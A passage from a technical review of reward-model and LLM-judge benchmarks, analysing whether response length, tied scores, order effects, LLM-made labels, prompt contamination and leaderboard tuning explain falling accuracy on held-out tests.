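| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | classifier | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
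| GPT-4.1 | judge | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | judge | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | classifier | 59.7 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-SFT-RM-RB2 | classifier | 59.7 | 74.0 | 81.2 | 83.1 | 69.2 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | judge | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 | 73.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | classifier | 85.9 | 57.7 | 74.9 | 74.5 | 71.7 | 71.5 |
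| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | classifier | 55.3 | 73.2 | 67.7 | 73.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o | judge | 46.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 | 60.9 |

First place depends on the question column. Twenty of the 22 models score between 46% and 61% on it, while the two Skywork-Reward-V2 classifiers score 86–88%. Those two are also unusually weak on retrieval, so their question and retrieval scores may have been swapped. Their overall scores are doubtful too, because the table lists 74.9% and 71.5% but the subset scores give 75.5% and 72.9%. Nearly all the other models' overall scores match their subset scores. Without the questions, GPT-4.1 leads with 77.5%, the best classifier is a 70-billion-parameter model with 76.9%, and the 3-billion-parameter model falls to around eighth place with 73.5%. Classifiers remain competitive with much larger LLM judges, but the claim that a tiny one beats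 them all depends on about 230 questions with odd results.

Accuracy doesn't fall with length across the four Long-form RewardBench subsets that use sets of four responses. Averaged over the 22 models, it is 74% on writing, which has the longest responses of these subsets, 72% on chat, 70% on retrieval and 60% on questions. The same models average 70.2% on Long-form RewardBench as a whole and 71.7% on RewardBench 2, which mostly uses sets of four short responses. Huang and colleagues see a significant gap between short and long material, and most of the models do score far higher on the original RewardBench, but that benchmark uses pairs, which are easier to get right by chance. The overall scores are therefore no evidence that length has a large effect, though they don't rule out an effect, because the rejected responses in Long-form RewardBench and RewardBench 2 may not be equally hard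 to reject.

### Mathematics

Classifiers fall behind on the reasoning subset. The 16 classifiers score between 65% and 79% on it, with a median of 69%. These scores reflect less skill than similar scores on writing, because the reasoning subset uses pairs, and an equally skilled model scores higher on pairs than on the sets of four used for writing.

Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to written reasoning, which lets a judge work through the solution, whereas a classifier has to rely on statistical features of the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 90.2%, fits this explanation well, but the other judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (70.3%), GPT-4o (73.1%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (73.4%), all score within the classifiers' range. Being able to write out an explanation evidently isn't enough, and a judge's skill at mathematics presumably matters too. These responses are also more than twice as long as those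 in any other subset, so length may contribute to the classifiers' weakness, but these results don't separate the effect of length from that of mathematical difficulty.

### Scoring one response at a time

LLM judges do much worse on Long-form RewardBench when they score each response separately than when they see all the candidates and select the best. GPT-4.1 drops from 74.6% to 53.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 69.2% to 36.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 69.0% to 29.2%.

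Most of this comes from ties for first place, which the benchmark counts as errors. Suppose a judge considers all four responses good and gives each one an 8 or a 9 at random. The chosen response is alone in first place only if it gets a 9 and the other three get an 8, which happens once in 16 times, or 6%. A judge that picks one of the four at random is right 25% of the time. Neither judge can tell which response is better, but the one that gives scores is right only about a quarter as often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the retrieval subset is 6.8% when it gives scores and 69.4% when it selects a response, a gap that is hard to explain without a large number of ties.

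Claude Opus 4 may be an exception. Its reported overall score is 58.9% when it scores responses separately, but its subset scores work out to about 73%, only a point below its result for selection. If the subset scores are right, it does better on questions and chat when it scores responses separately, so ties aren't inevitable with this format.

*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general argument for comparing responses directly, pointing out that a score such as "8/10" for creative writing is ambiguous without something to compare it with, while a preference between two texts doesn't need a fixed scale. A classifier's scores have no fixed scale either, but Bradley-Terry training is based on comparisons.

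Huang and colleagues found that most judges fine-tuned for evaluation had overfitted to choosing between two responses. RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-32B gave invalid output 47% of the time when scoring responses separately and 23% when selecting from four. Selene-1-Mini gave invalid output only 8% of the time when selecting, but failed 71% of the time when scoring.

### Expert labels and much longer responses

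LongJudgeBench contains human-labeled responses that average 9,250 tokens. Chen and colleagues built it by combining six datasets. In some, the judge scores one document at a time, and in others it compares two documents or ranks four. To get a common measure, they convert scores and rankings into comparisons between documents written for the same task. A verdict is correct if it matches the experts' preference. A tied score counts as correct only if the experts also rated the two documents equal. In one dataset, VerifyBench, the judge only decides whether an answer is right.

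The next table shows the results without rubrics or references. The mean is over the eight judge configurations: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3-Max, and Qwen3-32B with and without its thinking mode.

| Dataset and task | Mean length (tokens) | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench: score a Chinese research report | 18,013 | 55% | 38–64% |
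| RealDeepResearch: score a formatted report | 10,131 | 42% | 35–51% |
| SurGE: rank four scientific surveys by structure | 28,758 | 55% | 23–71% |
| SurGE: rank the same surveys by content | 28,758 | 58% | 28–78% |
| WritingPreferenceBench (sample): choose between two creative texts | 3,509 | 58% | 51–64% |
| VerifyBench: decide whether a final answer is correct | 3,053 | 55% | 40–71% |
| MA: choose the more insightful of two medical reviews | 4,764 | 52% | 41–57% |

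Once again, the tasks with the longest documents aren't the ones with the lowest accuracy. The surveys average almost 29,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agrees with the experts on 78% of comparisons about their content. On the medical reviews, which are a sixth as long, no judge gets above 57%. (Chen and colleagues also compared shorter and longer responses within each dataset, and the trend differed from one dataset to another.)

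The mean of 53% is close to the 50% that Chen and colleagues use as a random baseline, but that baseline is too high for datasets where judges can give tied scores. They call even the 56% average over all their settings, including those with rubrics or references, only slightly above the baseline. On RealDeepResearch, GPT-4o-mini has the lowest accuracy of the eight judges, 35%. Yet its ranking of the reports matches the experts' ranking better than any other unaided judge's does, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.35, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. A judge that put the reports in a sensible order but gave many of them the same score would produce both results. So tied scores account for part of the apparent failure on reports, as they do for the low scores for separate scoring on Long-form RewardBench.

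The VerifyBench sample comes from the benchmark's hard version, which consists of cases on which strong models disagreed. Low accuracy there is partly a result of that selection.

The experts didn't fully agree with one another, which limits the accuracy we can expect from a judge. On DeepResearch Bench, three experts scored each report, and their agreement was 68%. The average unaided judge reached 55%, and the best one, Kimi-K2.6, reached 64%. For RealDeepResearch, Chen and colleagues report a reliability of 0.76 for the average of two experts' scores, which implies about 0.61 for a single expert. The unaided judges' rank correlations with the two-expert average range from 0.18 to 0.35. These correlations aren't strictly comparable with the reliability figures, because they only compare documents on the same task, but the judges do seem to fall well short of a single expert. They did worse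 on these documents than on the plain-text reports, possibly because the expert scores also cover presentation, including how well the text and figures work together.

### Two reports that judges overrated

Chen and colleagues describe two long reports that Qwen3-Max scored far higher than the experts did. The first answers a question in computational chemistry. The user wanted to simulate an external electric field around a single-atom catalyst in the program Gaussian, but didn't know how the molecule was oriented. The direction of the field matters, so the hard part is handling the uncertain orientation. The report is about 12,000 tokens long and mostly covers the program's syntax and other general topics, with a few sentences on the actual problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, and the experts gave it 5.87.

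In the second case, the user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, which Anthropic had recently released. The 14,000-token report mainly covers a different feature, response streaming in Anthropic's Messages API. The judge treated the two as the same and scored the report 8.85, while the experts scored it 5.37.

In both cases the report is fluent and well organised but mostly doesn't answer the question. That fault would be easier to catch in a short answer, which would contain little else, so length can hide it even when the judge can process every token. To catch the second error, the judge must also know that the two features are different, and a shorter report wouldn't have helped with that. Two cases can't show how common either mistake is, and some of the gap could come from a judge that gives high scores to everything, which wouldn't make comparisons between reports less accurate.

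### Verdicts that depend on the order

For the creative texts and the medical reviews, Chen and colleagues showed each pair to the judge twice, reversing the order the second time. They counted how often the judge picked the same position both times, which meant it had chosen a different text each time.

This happened with 10.6% of the creative text pairs for Kimi-K2.6, 43% for Qwen3-Max, 62% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. On the medical reviews, the rate ranged from 21% for Qwen3-32B without thinking to 56% for GPT-5.2.

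If a judge contradicts itself when the two responses are swapped, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so each such pair pulls its accuracy towards 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has an accuracy of 58.4% on the creative texts and contradicts itself on 163 of the 263 pairs. On the other 100, it agrees with the human label 72 times. Kimi-K2.6 has an accuracy of 55.9% and contradicts itself on only 28 pairs, but it agrees with the human label on just 133 of the remaining 235, or 57%. The two judges therefore have similar accuracy for different reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often has no stable preference but does fairly well when it has one, while Kimi-K2.6 nearly always has a stable preference but often disagrees with the annotators.

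LongJudgeBench has no results for classifiers, so the 53% is evidence only about LLM judges. Most of these tests involve comparing scores and could be run on a classifier, but many of the reports would exceed the 16,000-token training limit of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models.

### Do LLM-made labels favour some models?

Chen and colleagues object that Long-form RewardBench is a poor test of LLM judges because LLM judges made most of its labels. The test could be circular, scoring a model higher for sharing the biases of GPT-4o and Gemini.

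The results don't show the simplest form of this bias. GPT-4o, which scored the responses for the labels, has the lowest overall score of the 22 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of the model that confirmed the labels, averages 67% on the four LLM-labelled subsets and does best in mathematics, where the labels come from checking answers. The two 70-billion-parameter classifiers in the table average 75–76% on the LLM-labelled subsets, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 73%. If the labels favoured models of the same type, the classifiers should have done worse than the judges.

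But classifiers can learn LLM preferences from their training data. Most of the labels in the Skywork training collection, for example, come from GPT-4 or an older reward model. A classifier trained on them could agree with GPT-4o and Gemini about long responses because it learned from similar sources, and still disagree with human readers.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how large this effect could be. Its story benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 sets of four stories, with one chosen story in each. In 509 sets, a human wrote the chosen story and LLMs wrote the other three, and annotators confirmed that the human one was the best. In the other 624, LLMs wrote all four. For each of these sets, four LLMs proposed a ranking and people checked it, or ranked the stories themselves if the LLMs disagreed too much.

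Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 picks the best of four responses 73.8% of the time on the writing subset of Long-form RewardBench. It scores 31.0% on StoryRMB, where guessing would give 25%. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scores 72.2% and 32.7%, respectively.

Xia and colleagues found that reward models do much worse when the best story is by a human, so a preference for LLM writing explains part of the drop, but not all of it. Even if the 8-billion-parameter classifier had failed on every set with a human story, its overall score implies at most 56% accuracy on the sets written entirely by LLMs, far below 73.8%. The prompts also differ, and Long-form RewardBench keeps only sets with a clear winner, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the labels. But good results on LLM-labelled writing don't guarantee good results when people help decide the labels.

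Among the models without special training, GPT-4o scores highest on StoryRMB, at 66.3%, while the classifiers score between 15% and 50%. On Long-form RewardBench the order is reversed, and GPT-4o scores lowest. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the classifiers' high scores on writing than to the scores of the judges it was meant for.

### Is creative writing hard to judge because it is long?

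Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried in *Beyond Correctness* to test judgements of style and creativity separately from error detection. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, ranging from poems and scripts to advertising copy. Twenty LLMs wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed the roughly 15% that had serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored the texts from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too far apart.

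In English, the chosen texts are still longer on average, at 1,450 words against 840 for the rejected ones, although the medians (962 and 792) are closer. A preference for longer texts might therefore help a reward model somewhat.

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | classifier | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | classifier | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | classifier | 46.8% | 51.2% |
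| AceMath-7B | classifier | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | reasoning reward model | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | reasoning reward model | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | reasoning reward model | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Mean of 14 LLM judges | judges without special training | 55.5% | 52.0% |

Ying and colleagues contrast 52.7% for classifiers with 81.8% for generative reward models that reason before they decide, and conclude that judging subjective quality may require intermediate reasoning. But the 52.7% is an average over four classifiers and two languages, while the 81.8% is the best reasoning model's result in English. Averaged the same way, the three reasoning models reach about 65%, or 58% without RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. In English, the best classifier is level with the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model.

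Reasoning didn't help the LLM judges either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason first, scored 68.7%. It is unclear why RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B was so accurate, and there is some doubt about the result itself, because Ying and colleagues put the best bilingual reward model at only 62.5% in their discussion. That figure fits the 14-billion-parameter model and contradicts their table.

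Among the classifiers, the English scores for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B are identical in seven of the eight genres, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. AceMath is also a reward model for mathematics, so poor accuracy on poetry would not be surprising. The remaining classifier scores are still low, but RM-Mistral's 62.6% on 1,200 pairs is well above chance.

Large swings in accuracy between genres are less informative when the genres contain few pairs. AceMath gets 18.2% on Chinese poetry and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gets 81.8%, but these percentages fit a group of only 11 pairs, which would make the scores two and nine out of 11. English scripts also appear to have only 23 pairs, but 13 of the 14 LLM judges score below 50% on them, so judges from several companies seem to prefer the scripts that the annotators liked less.

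Creative writing is difficult to judge even at a few hundred words. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,480 pairs of stories that people wrote for a Reddit forum, with upvotes as labels. The stories average 550 words, none exceeds 2,048 tokens, and the pairs are balanced so that the longer story wins about as often as the shorter one. The best LLM judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of pairs, and small open models agreed on 56–60%. In LongJudgeBench's sample of creative texts, accuracy doesn't fall as the texts get longer.

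Two of the judges appear in both studies. DeepSeek-R1 falls from 71% on LitBench to 49.3% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, and o4-mini falls from 70% to 56.6%. The texts in the second benchmark are longer, but LLMs wrote all of them, and the filtering removed many of the weaknesses that would make a bad text easy to spot. Those two differences seem more likely to explain the drop than a few hundred extra words.

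When quality is subjective, reward models lose accuracy at least partly because they haven't learned to recognise qualities that readers broadly agree on. Disagreement among readers can't be the whole explanation, since training on the right kind of preference improves accuracy. Fein and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry classifier on 43,827 pairs of older stories from the same forum, and it reached 78% accuracy, five points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A generative model trained to output only "A" or "B" did equally well. Wei and colleagues trained a judge of the same size on the same stories, along with some short greetings, and it reached 80.7%. On StoryRMB, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that Xia and colleagues trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories gets 75.0%, against 66.3% for GPT-4o.

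In LitBench, Fein and colleagues trained the generative model to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1 before giving its verdict, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports the opposite for creative writing, where judges trained to reason were more accurate than those that only answered. Its main experiments differed in using reinforcement learning, and imitating written explanations brought a smaller gain in that study. Neither result settles whether reasoning helps in general.

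Disagreement among readers limits how accurate a reward model can be, but none of these benchmarks measures that disagreement well. In WritingPreferenceBench, at least two of three annotators agreed with each label, so an average annotator agrees with between 67% and 100% of the labels. Fein and colleagues also tested their classifier on new stories. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the classifier picked the best and the worst, and 10 to 13 people compared each pair. They preferred the classifier's top choice 57% of the time and its bottom choice 41% of the time, a small gap for the two extremes of 64 stories. The classifier had learned from stories by people, so it may have transferred poorly to stories by LLMs. The small gap may also reflect disagreement among readers, because the 57% counts individual choices, whereas upvotes combine many readers' opinions. Individuals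 can disagree about a story even when the majority view is clear.

How much people disagree about chatbot answers may depend on how the disagreement is measured. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 people who voted on chatbot answers in an online arena. The researchers ranked the chatbots separately from each person's votes and compared these rankings with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.04 when they used Bradley-Terry models and 0.43 when they used Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

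## What besides length lowers scores on held-out benchmarks?

Most of the drop in scores on newer benchmarks already appears on one with short responses. Huang and colleagues list 14 classifiers with scores on both versions of RewardBench and on their own Long-form RewardBench. The classifiers average 89.9% on RewardBench, 71.3% on RewardBench 2 and 69.8% on Long-form RewardBench. Responses average 195 tokens in RewardBench and 312 in RewardBench 2, so length can hardly explain the fall of almost 19 points between them. Scores fall another 1.5 points on Long-form RewardBench, where responses are about ten times as long.

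The table shows eight of the 14. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Long-form RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 72.7 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 68.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 69.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 68.2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 92.9 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
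| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 90.2 | 76.1 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-SFT-RM-RB2 | 88.9 | 72.2 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 84.6 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| **Mean of all 14** | **89.9** | **71.3** | **69.8** |

Each of the 14 reward models loses between 14 and 24 points from RewardBench to RewardBench 2. From RewardBench 2 to Long-form RewardBench, five gain and only URM loses more than six points. Long-form RewardBench includes some mathematics pairs, but the average without them is 70.0%, so they don't hide a larger fall.

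The 1.5 points do not measure how much length lowers scores. Huang and colleagues list only the top performers on their benchmark, so a classifier whose accuracy fell sharply on long responses would be missing from the table. The tasks also differ, and the lack of close comparisons in the long benchmark may offset some of the difficulty that length adds.

One classifier outside the 14 may be an exception. Huang and colleagues give Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B a RewardBench 2 score of 74.5%, but Liu and colleagues, who trained it, and Malik and colleagues, who built the benchmark, both report 84.1%. With the higher figure, it loses 12.6 points on long responses, about as much as it loses between the two short benchmarks. Its 3-billion-parameter sibling learned from the same data and loses nothing, with 74.7% on RewardBench 2 and 74.9% on the long responses. (The long-form scores of both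 models are uncertain, as the previous section explained.)

### Four responses instead of two

*RewardBench* (2024) uses pairs of responses, while *RewardBench 2* mostly uses sets of four. If errors are independent, as in the first section's example, a reward model with 90% accuracy on pairs would score about 73% (0.9³) on sets of four, and one with 95% would score about 86%.

In practice, errors cluster. All three comparisons in a set involve the same chosen response, so a reward model that scores that response too low may well rank all three others above it. Prompts also vary in difficulty. Suppose a model is always right on 80% of prompts and gives random scores on the rest. Its pairwise accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, and its accuracy on sets of four is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85%, well above the 73% expected if errors were independent.

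A model with 90% pairwise accuracy scores between 70% and 90% on sets of four, depending on how its errors are distributed. It scores 70% if every error is in a different set and 90% if the errors always fall three to a set.

The same reasoning gives a minimum score for each classifier in the table, assuming it is as accurate on the pairs within RewardBench 2's sets as on those in RewardBench. INF-ORM is wrong on 4.9% of RewardBench pairs, so its minimum is 1 − 3 × 0.049 = 85.3%. It scores 76.5%, so at least nine of the 19 points it loses must come from something other than the number of responses. For the Allen Institute for AI's Llama-3.1-70B model, the minimum is 70.6% and the actual score is 76.1%. The number of responses could therefore explain its whole drop, but only if it rarely made more than one error in the same set.

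On RMB, another benchmark of short responses, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 86.4% overall and 82.5% on the best-of-N part. If the overall score is a plain average of the pairwise and best-of-N scores, the model scores 90.3% on pairs, about eight points higher than on best-of-N. This gap is a rough estimate of how much the best-of-N format lowers accuracy, and it is less than half the average drop between the two RewardBench versions.

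A model can score higher on sets of four than on pairs if the material is easier. In Subramanian's tests, the decision model DReX-Max scored 83.7% on JudgeBench's pairs and 87.0% on a sample of 300 sets of four from RewardBench 2. Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning scored 88.5% on the same sample, so using sets of four doesn't by itself keep scores in the 70s.

### What separates the good response from the bad ones

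INF-ORM's scores on the six domains of RewardBench 2 range from 41.9% to 96.4%:

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must do | INF-ORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 450 | prefer the right choice between complying and refusing | 96.4% |
| Focus | 495 | reject answers to a slightly different question | 90.3% |
| Ties | 102 | put every correct answer above every wrong one | 86.2% |
| Factuality | 475 | reject answers with factual errors | 74.1% |
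| Mathematics | 183 | find the correct solution | 69.9% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | find the answer that obeys an exact constraint | 41.9% |

A typical focus prompt asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the rejected responses discuss its effects on the environment or public opinion instead. In the precise-instructions domain, a user asks for the root meaning of "politics" and wants an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four answers are sensible, but only one has the emojis in the right places. Malik and colleagues took all four from the same language model so that they would differ in whether they met the constraint, not in general writing quality. A classifier therefore can't succeed here by recognising the stronger writer, though doing so may help it on Long-form RewardBench.

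The overall score weights each domain equally, although there are three times as many focus prompts as precise-instruction prompts. If every prompt counted equally, INF-ORM would score about 81% instead of 76.5%, so the weighting accounts for nearly five points of the drop from its RewardBench score.

Scores also depend on how a benchmark's developers produce the bad responses. For the factuality domain, Malik and colleagues used both ordinary mistakes by language models and mistakes they had instructed a model to make. The ordinary mistakes were harder for reward models to detect. A benchmark built on deliberate mistakes can therefore overstate how well a reward model detects ordinary ones.

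Which model wrote the responses has a smaller effect. In a separate test with 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models. Reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model, or a closely related model, slightly higher than other reward models did. If most chosen responses in a benchmark come from one family of models, reward models built on that family have a small advantage.

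The choice of training data can change a reward model's score in a single domain by more than 20 points. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry loss on two datasets. With the Skywork data, it scored 93.7% on focus and 62.9% on factuality. With the Tulu data, about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, it scored 71.3% on focus and 74.3% on factuality. The overall averages were closer, at 66.7% for Skywork and 63.5% for Tulu. A new benchmark made up mainly of factual questions would make the Skywork model appear to generalise badly, even if every response were short.

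### New prompts and leaked ones

RewardBench takes many of its prompts from older tests. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) lists MT-Bench and AlpacaEval among its sources. Such prompts circulate widely and can end up in training data. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's developers, measured the benchmark's overlap with the first Skywork collection. He found that 673 of the 2,985 prompts in RewardBench, or 23%, shared a run of at least seven words with the collection. Of these, 530 were about mathematics or code.

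The developers of the Magpie data produced it by giving Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and having it generate the user's question. Lambert suspects that Llama had been trained on some of the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them, so the overlap probably arose without anyone copying the benchmark.

When Liu and colleagues cleaned the collection, they removed matching pairs only from its largest affected part, which left 445 matching training prompts. The scores hardly changed when they retrained without those 445 as well. They also found 15,349 matching prompts in Preference 700K and 2,394 in Nectar, two other popular collections.

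As the first section noted, training on the cleaned data slightly raised RewardBench scores. This is plausible because only the prompts overlapped. The responses in the affected part came from Llama 3.1 405B and the labels from ArmoRM, so the training pairs didn't show which response was labeled better in RewardBench. This contamination can't explain much of the fall between the benchmarks, at least for the Skywork models.

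Malik and colleagues used classifiers to sort the unreleased user questions for RewardBench 2 by quality and topic, and checked that none overlapped with 20 widely used evaluations. Filtering and manual checks reduced an initial set of about 3,000 prompts to 1,865. These user questions supply four of the benchmark's domains. The safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a published collection, and the researchers wrote the prompts for the ties domain.

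Accuracy seems to depend far more on what the reward model has to check than on whether it might have seen the prompt. The focus and precise-instructions domains both use new prompts, but INF-ORM scores 90.3% on focus and 41.9% on precise instructions, so new prompts alone don't make a benchmark hard.

Word matching can also miss a paraphrased question, or a multiple-choice question with its options in a different order, because it may share no long run of words with the original. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, therefore looked for overfitting without matching words. The 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench include an instruction for the language model to repeat its answer letter five times at the end, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, which left the correct answers unchanged, and scored five Skywork classifiers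 again.

| Classifier | Original | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B v0.1 | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B v0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The 40M model, an experimental version with extra training pairs, loses 21 correct verdicts, while the standard version loses seven. Wang takes this as a sign, but not proof, that the 40M model had overfitted to JudgeBench, possibly because its training data contained similar questions. The other four also lose about five points each, perhaps because the repeated letters make the final answer easier to find. So a formatting detail that doesn't affect correctness changes accuracy by more than most classifiers lose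 between RewardBench 2 and the long responses.

### Tuning to one leaderboard

When a developer trains 20 versions of a reward model and publishes the one with the best RewardBench score, that score is partly luck. The effect is small because the test is large. On 2,985 pairs, chance shifts the score of a model with 93% true accuracy by about half a point, and the best of 20 equally good versions would score about 0.9 points above its true accuracy.

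Systematic tuning can raise scores more. After releasing their first models, Liu and colleagues filtered their 80,000 training pairs down to 66,000 and later added 20,000 others. Their 27-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score rose from 93.8% to 96.8%. They didn't release the new models, partly because they couldn't tell whether the scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal. Other developers then built on the same work. In their second paper, Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

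Results from the 14 classifiers suggest that such gains carry over poorly. The Allen Institute trained seven of them for research on RewardBench 2, and the other seven come from other developers, including most of the leaders on the original benchmark.

| Group | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Long-form RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models from other developers | 93.1% | 72.4% | 68.9% |
| Seven Allen Institute models | 86.6% | 70.2% | 70.7% |

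The outside models lead the Allen Institute models by 6.6 points on RewardBench and 2.1 on RewardBench 2, but trail them by 1.7 on Long-form RewardBench. The Allen Institute models may have a small advantage on RewardBench 2, because each was chosen from several training runs for its high score there, but that wouldn't explain why they lead on Long-form RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two RewardBench versions agreed less closely for outside models than for their own, and they suggest that outside developers may have tuned to the first version.

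Across the 14 classifiers, the correlation between RewardBench and Long-form RewardBench scores is almost zero. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and Long-form RewardBench scores is 0.45. Fourteen models are too few for precise estimates, and including only top performers tends to weaken correlations. Still, RewardBench scores would not have helped someone choose among these classifiers for long responses.

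The correlation between two benchmarks can depend heavily on whether bad models are included. Across 17 of their own reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and a benchmark of human preferences from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had deliberately trained some of these models on reversed labels, with RewardBench 2 scores as low as 6%. For the same two benchmarks, Zhilin Wang cites a correlation of 0.03 from the second Skywork paper, which covers leading open models. Almost any benchmark can separate a working reward model from one trained on reversed labels, but it is much harder to predict which of two good models will do better on new material.

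### What a test of length would need

To measure the effect of length alone, a test has to keep everything else fixed. In the contract example from the first section, a judge would compare the same two answers, 90 days and 30 days, first with only the clause on the notice period, then with contract excerpts of 4,000, 16,000 and 60,000 tokens that contain it. The added text must not change which answer is right, and across the test the clause should appear equally often near the beginning, middle and end of the excerpts. Accuracy with the clause alone shows whether the judge can do the task at all, and any drop from that level comes from the added text.

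Using the same questions at each length also makes the test more precise. With 200 different questions at each of two lengths and an accuracy of about 70%, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is nine points. If the questions are the same and the judge's result changes between lengths on 15% of them, the margin is about five points.

Evaluations should also keep the number of responses per question and the source of the labels the same at every length, and report invalid outputs separately from wrong verdicts. Long responses are harder to control than long inputs, because making a response longer also changes its content. The best option is to plant the same flaw in short and long versions and keep the rest of each pair identical.

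None of the long-context benchmarks fully meets these conditions:

- Long-RewardBench has different questions and a different mix of tasks at each length, takes its labels from several automatic metrics, and combines invalid outputs with wrong verdicts.
- MemoryRewardBench uses pairs throughout, but its questions and types of flaw also vary with length, and it counts unreadable answers as errors.
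- Subramanian's rerun of Long-RewardBench reports rejected inputs separately for some models but keeps the original questions and labels.
- Long-form RewardBench gets its longest responses from mathematics, the one subset with pairs and with labels based on correct answers. It does report invalid outputs separately for the fine-tuned judges.
- LongJudgeBench has expert labels throughout, but Chen and colleagues combined six datasets that differ in subject and judging format as well as in length.

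A smaller experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of length. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 prompts from Long-form RewardBench at eight lengths each, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two copies of each answer, inserting a false or harmful statement into one and a correct or harmless counterpart at the same place in the other. The format, the kind of error and the source of the labels stayed the same at every length. But the surrounding text varied because Gemini wrote a separate answer for each length, and the team published results for only two models, one classifier and one LLM judge.

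## Why can a Bradley-Terry model fail outside its training data?

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from the differences between the two responses in each training pair. If the responses never differ in some quality, the model can't learn how much that quality matters, and testing on similar pairs won't reveal the gap. A model can therefore do well on its own validation split and badly on a benchmark with new kinds of responses, whatever their length. Other losses have the same problem when trained on the same pairs, although a few weaknesses are specific to the Bradley-Terry loss.

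### A quality that never varies

Suppose two features describe every response: how detailed it is, and how faithful it is to the documents in the prompt. The true reward is

reward = 1 × detail + 3 × faithfulness,

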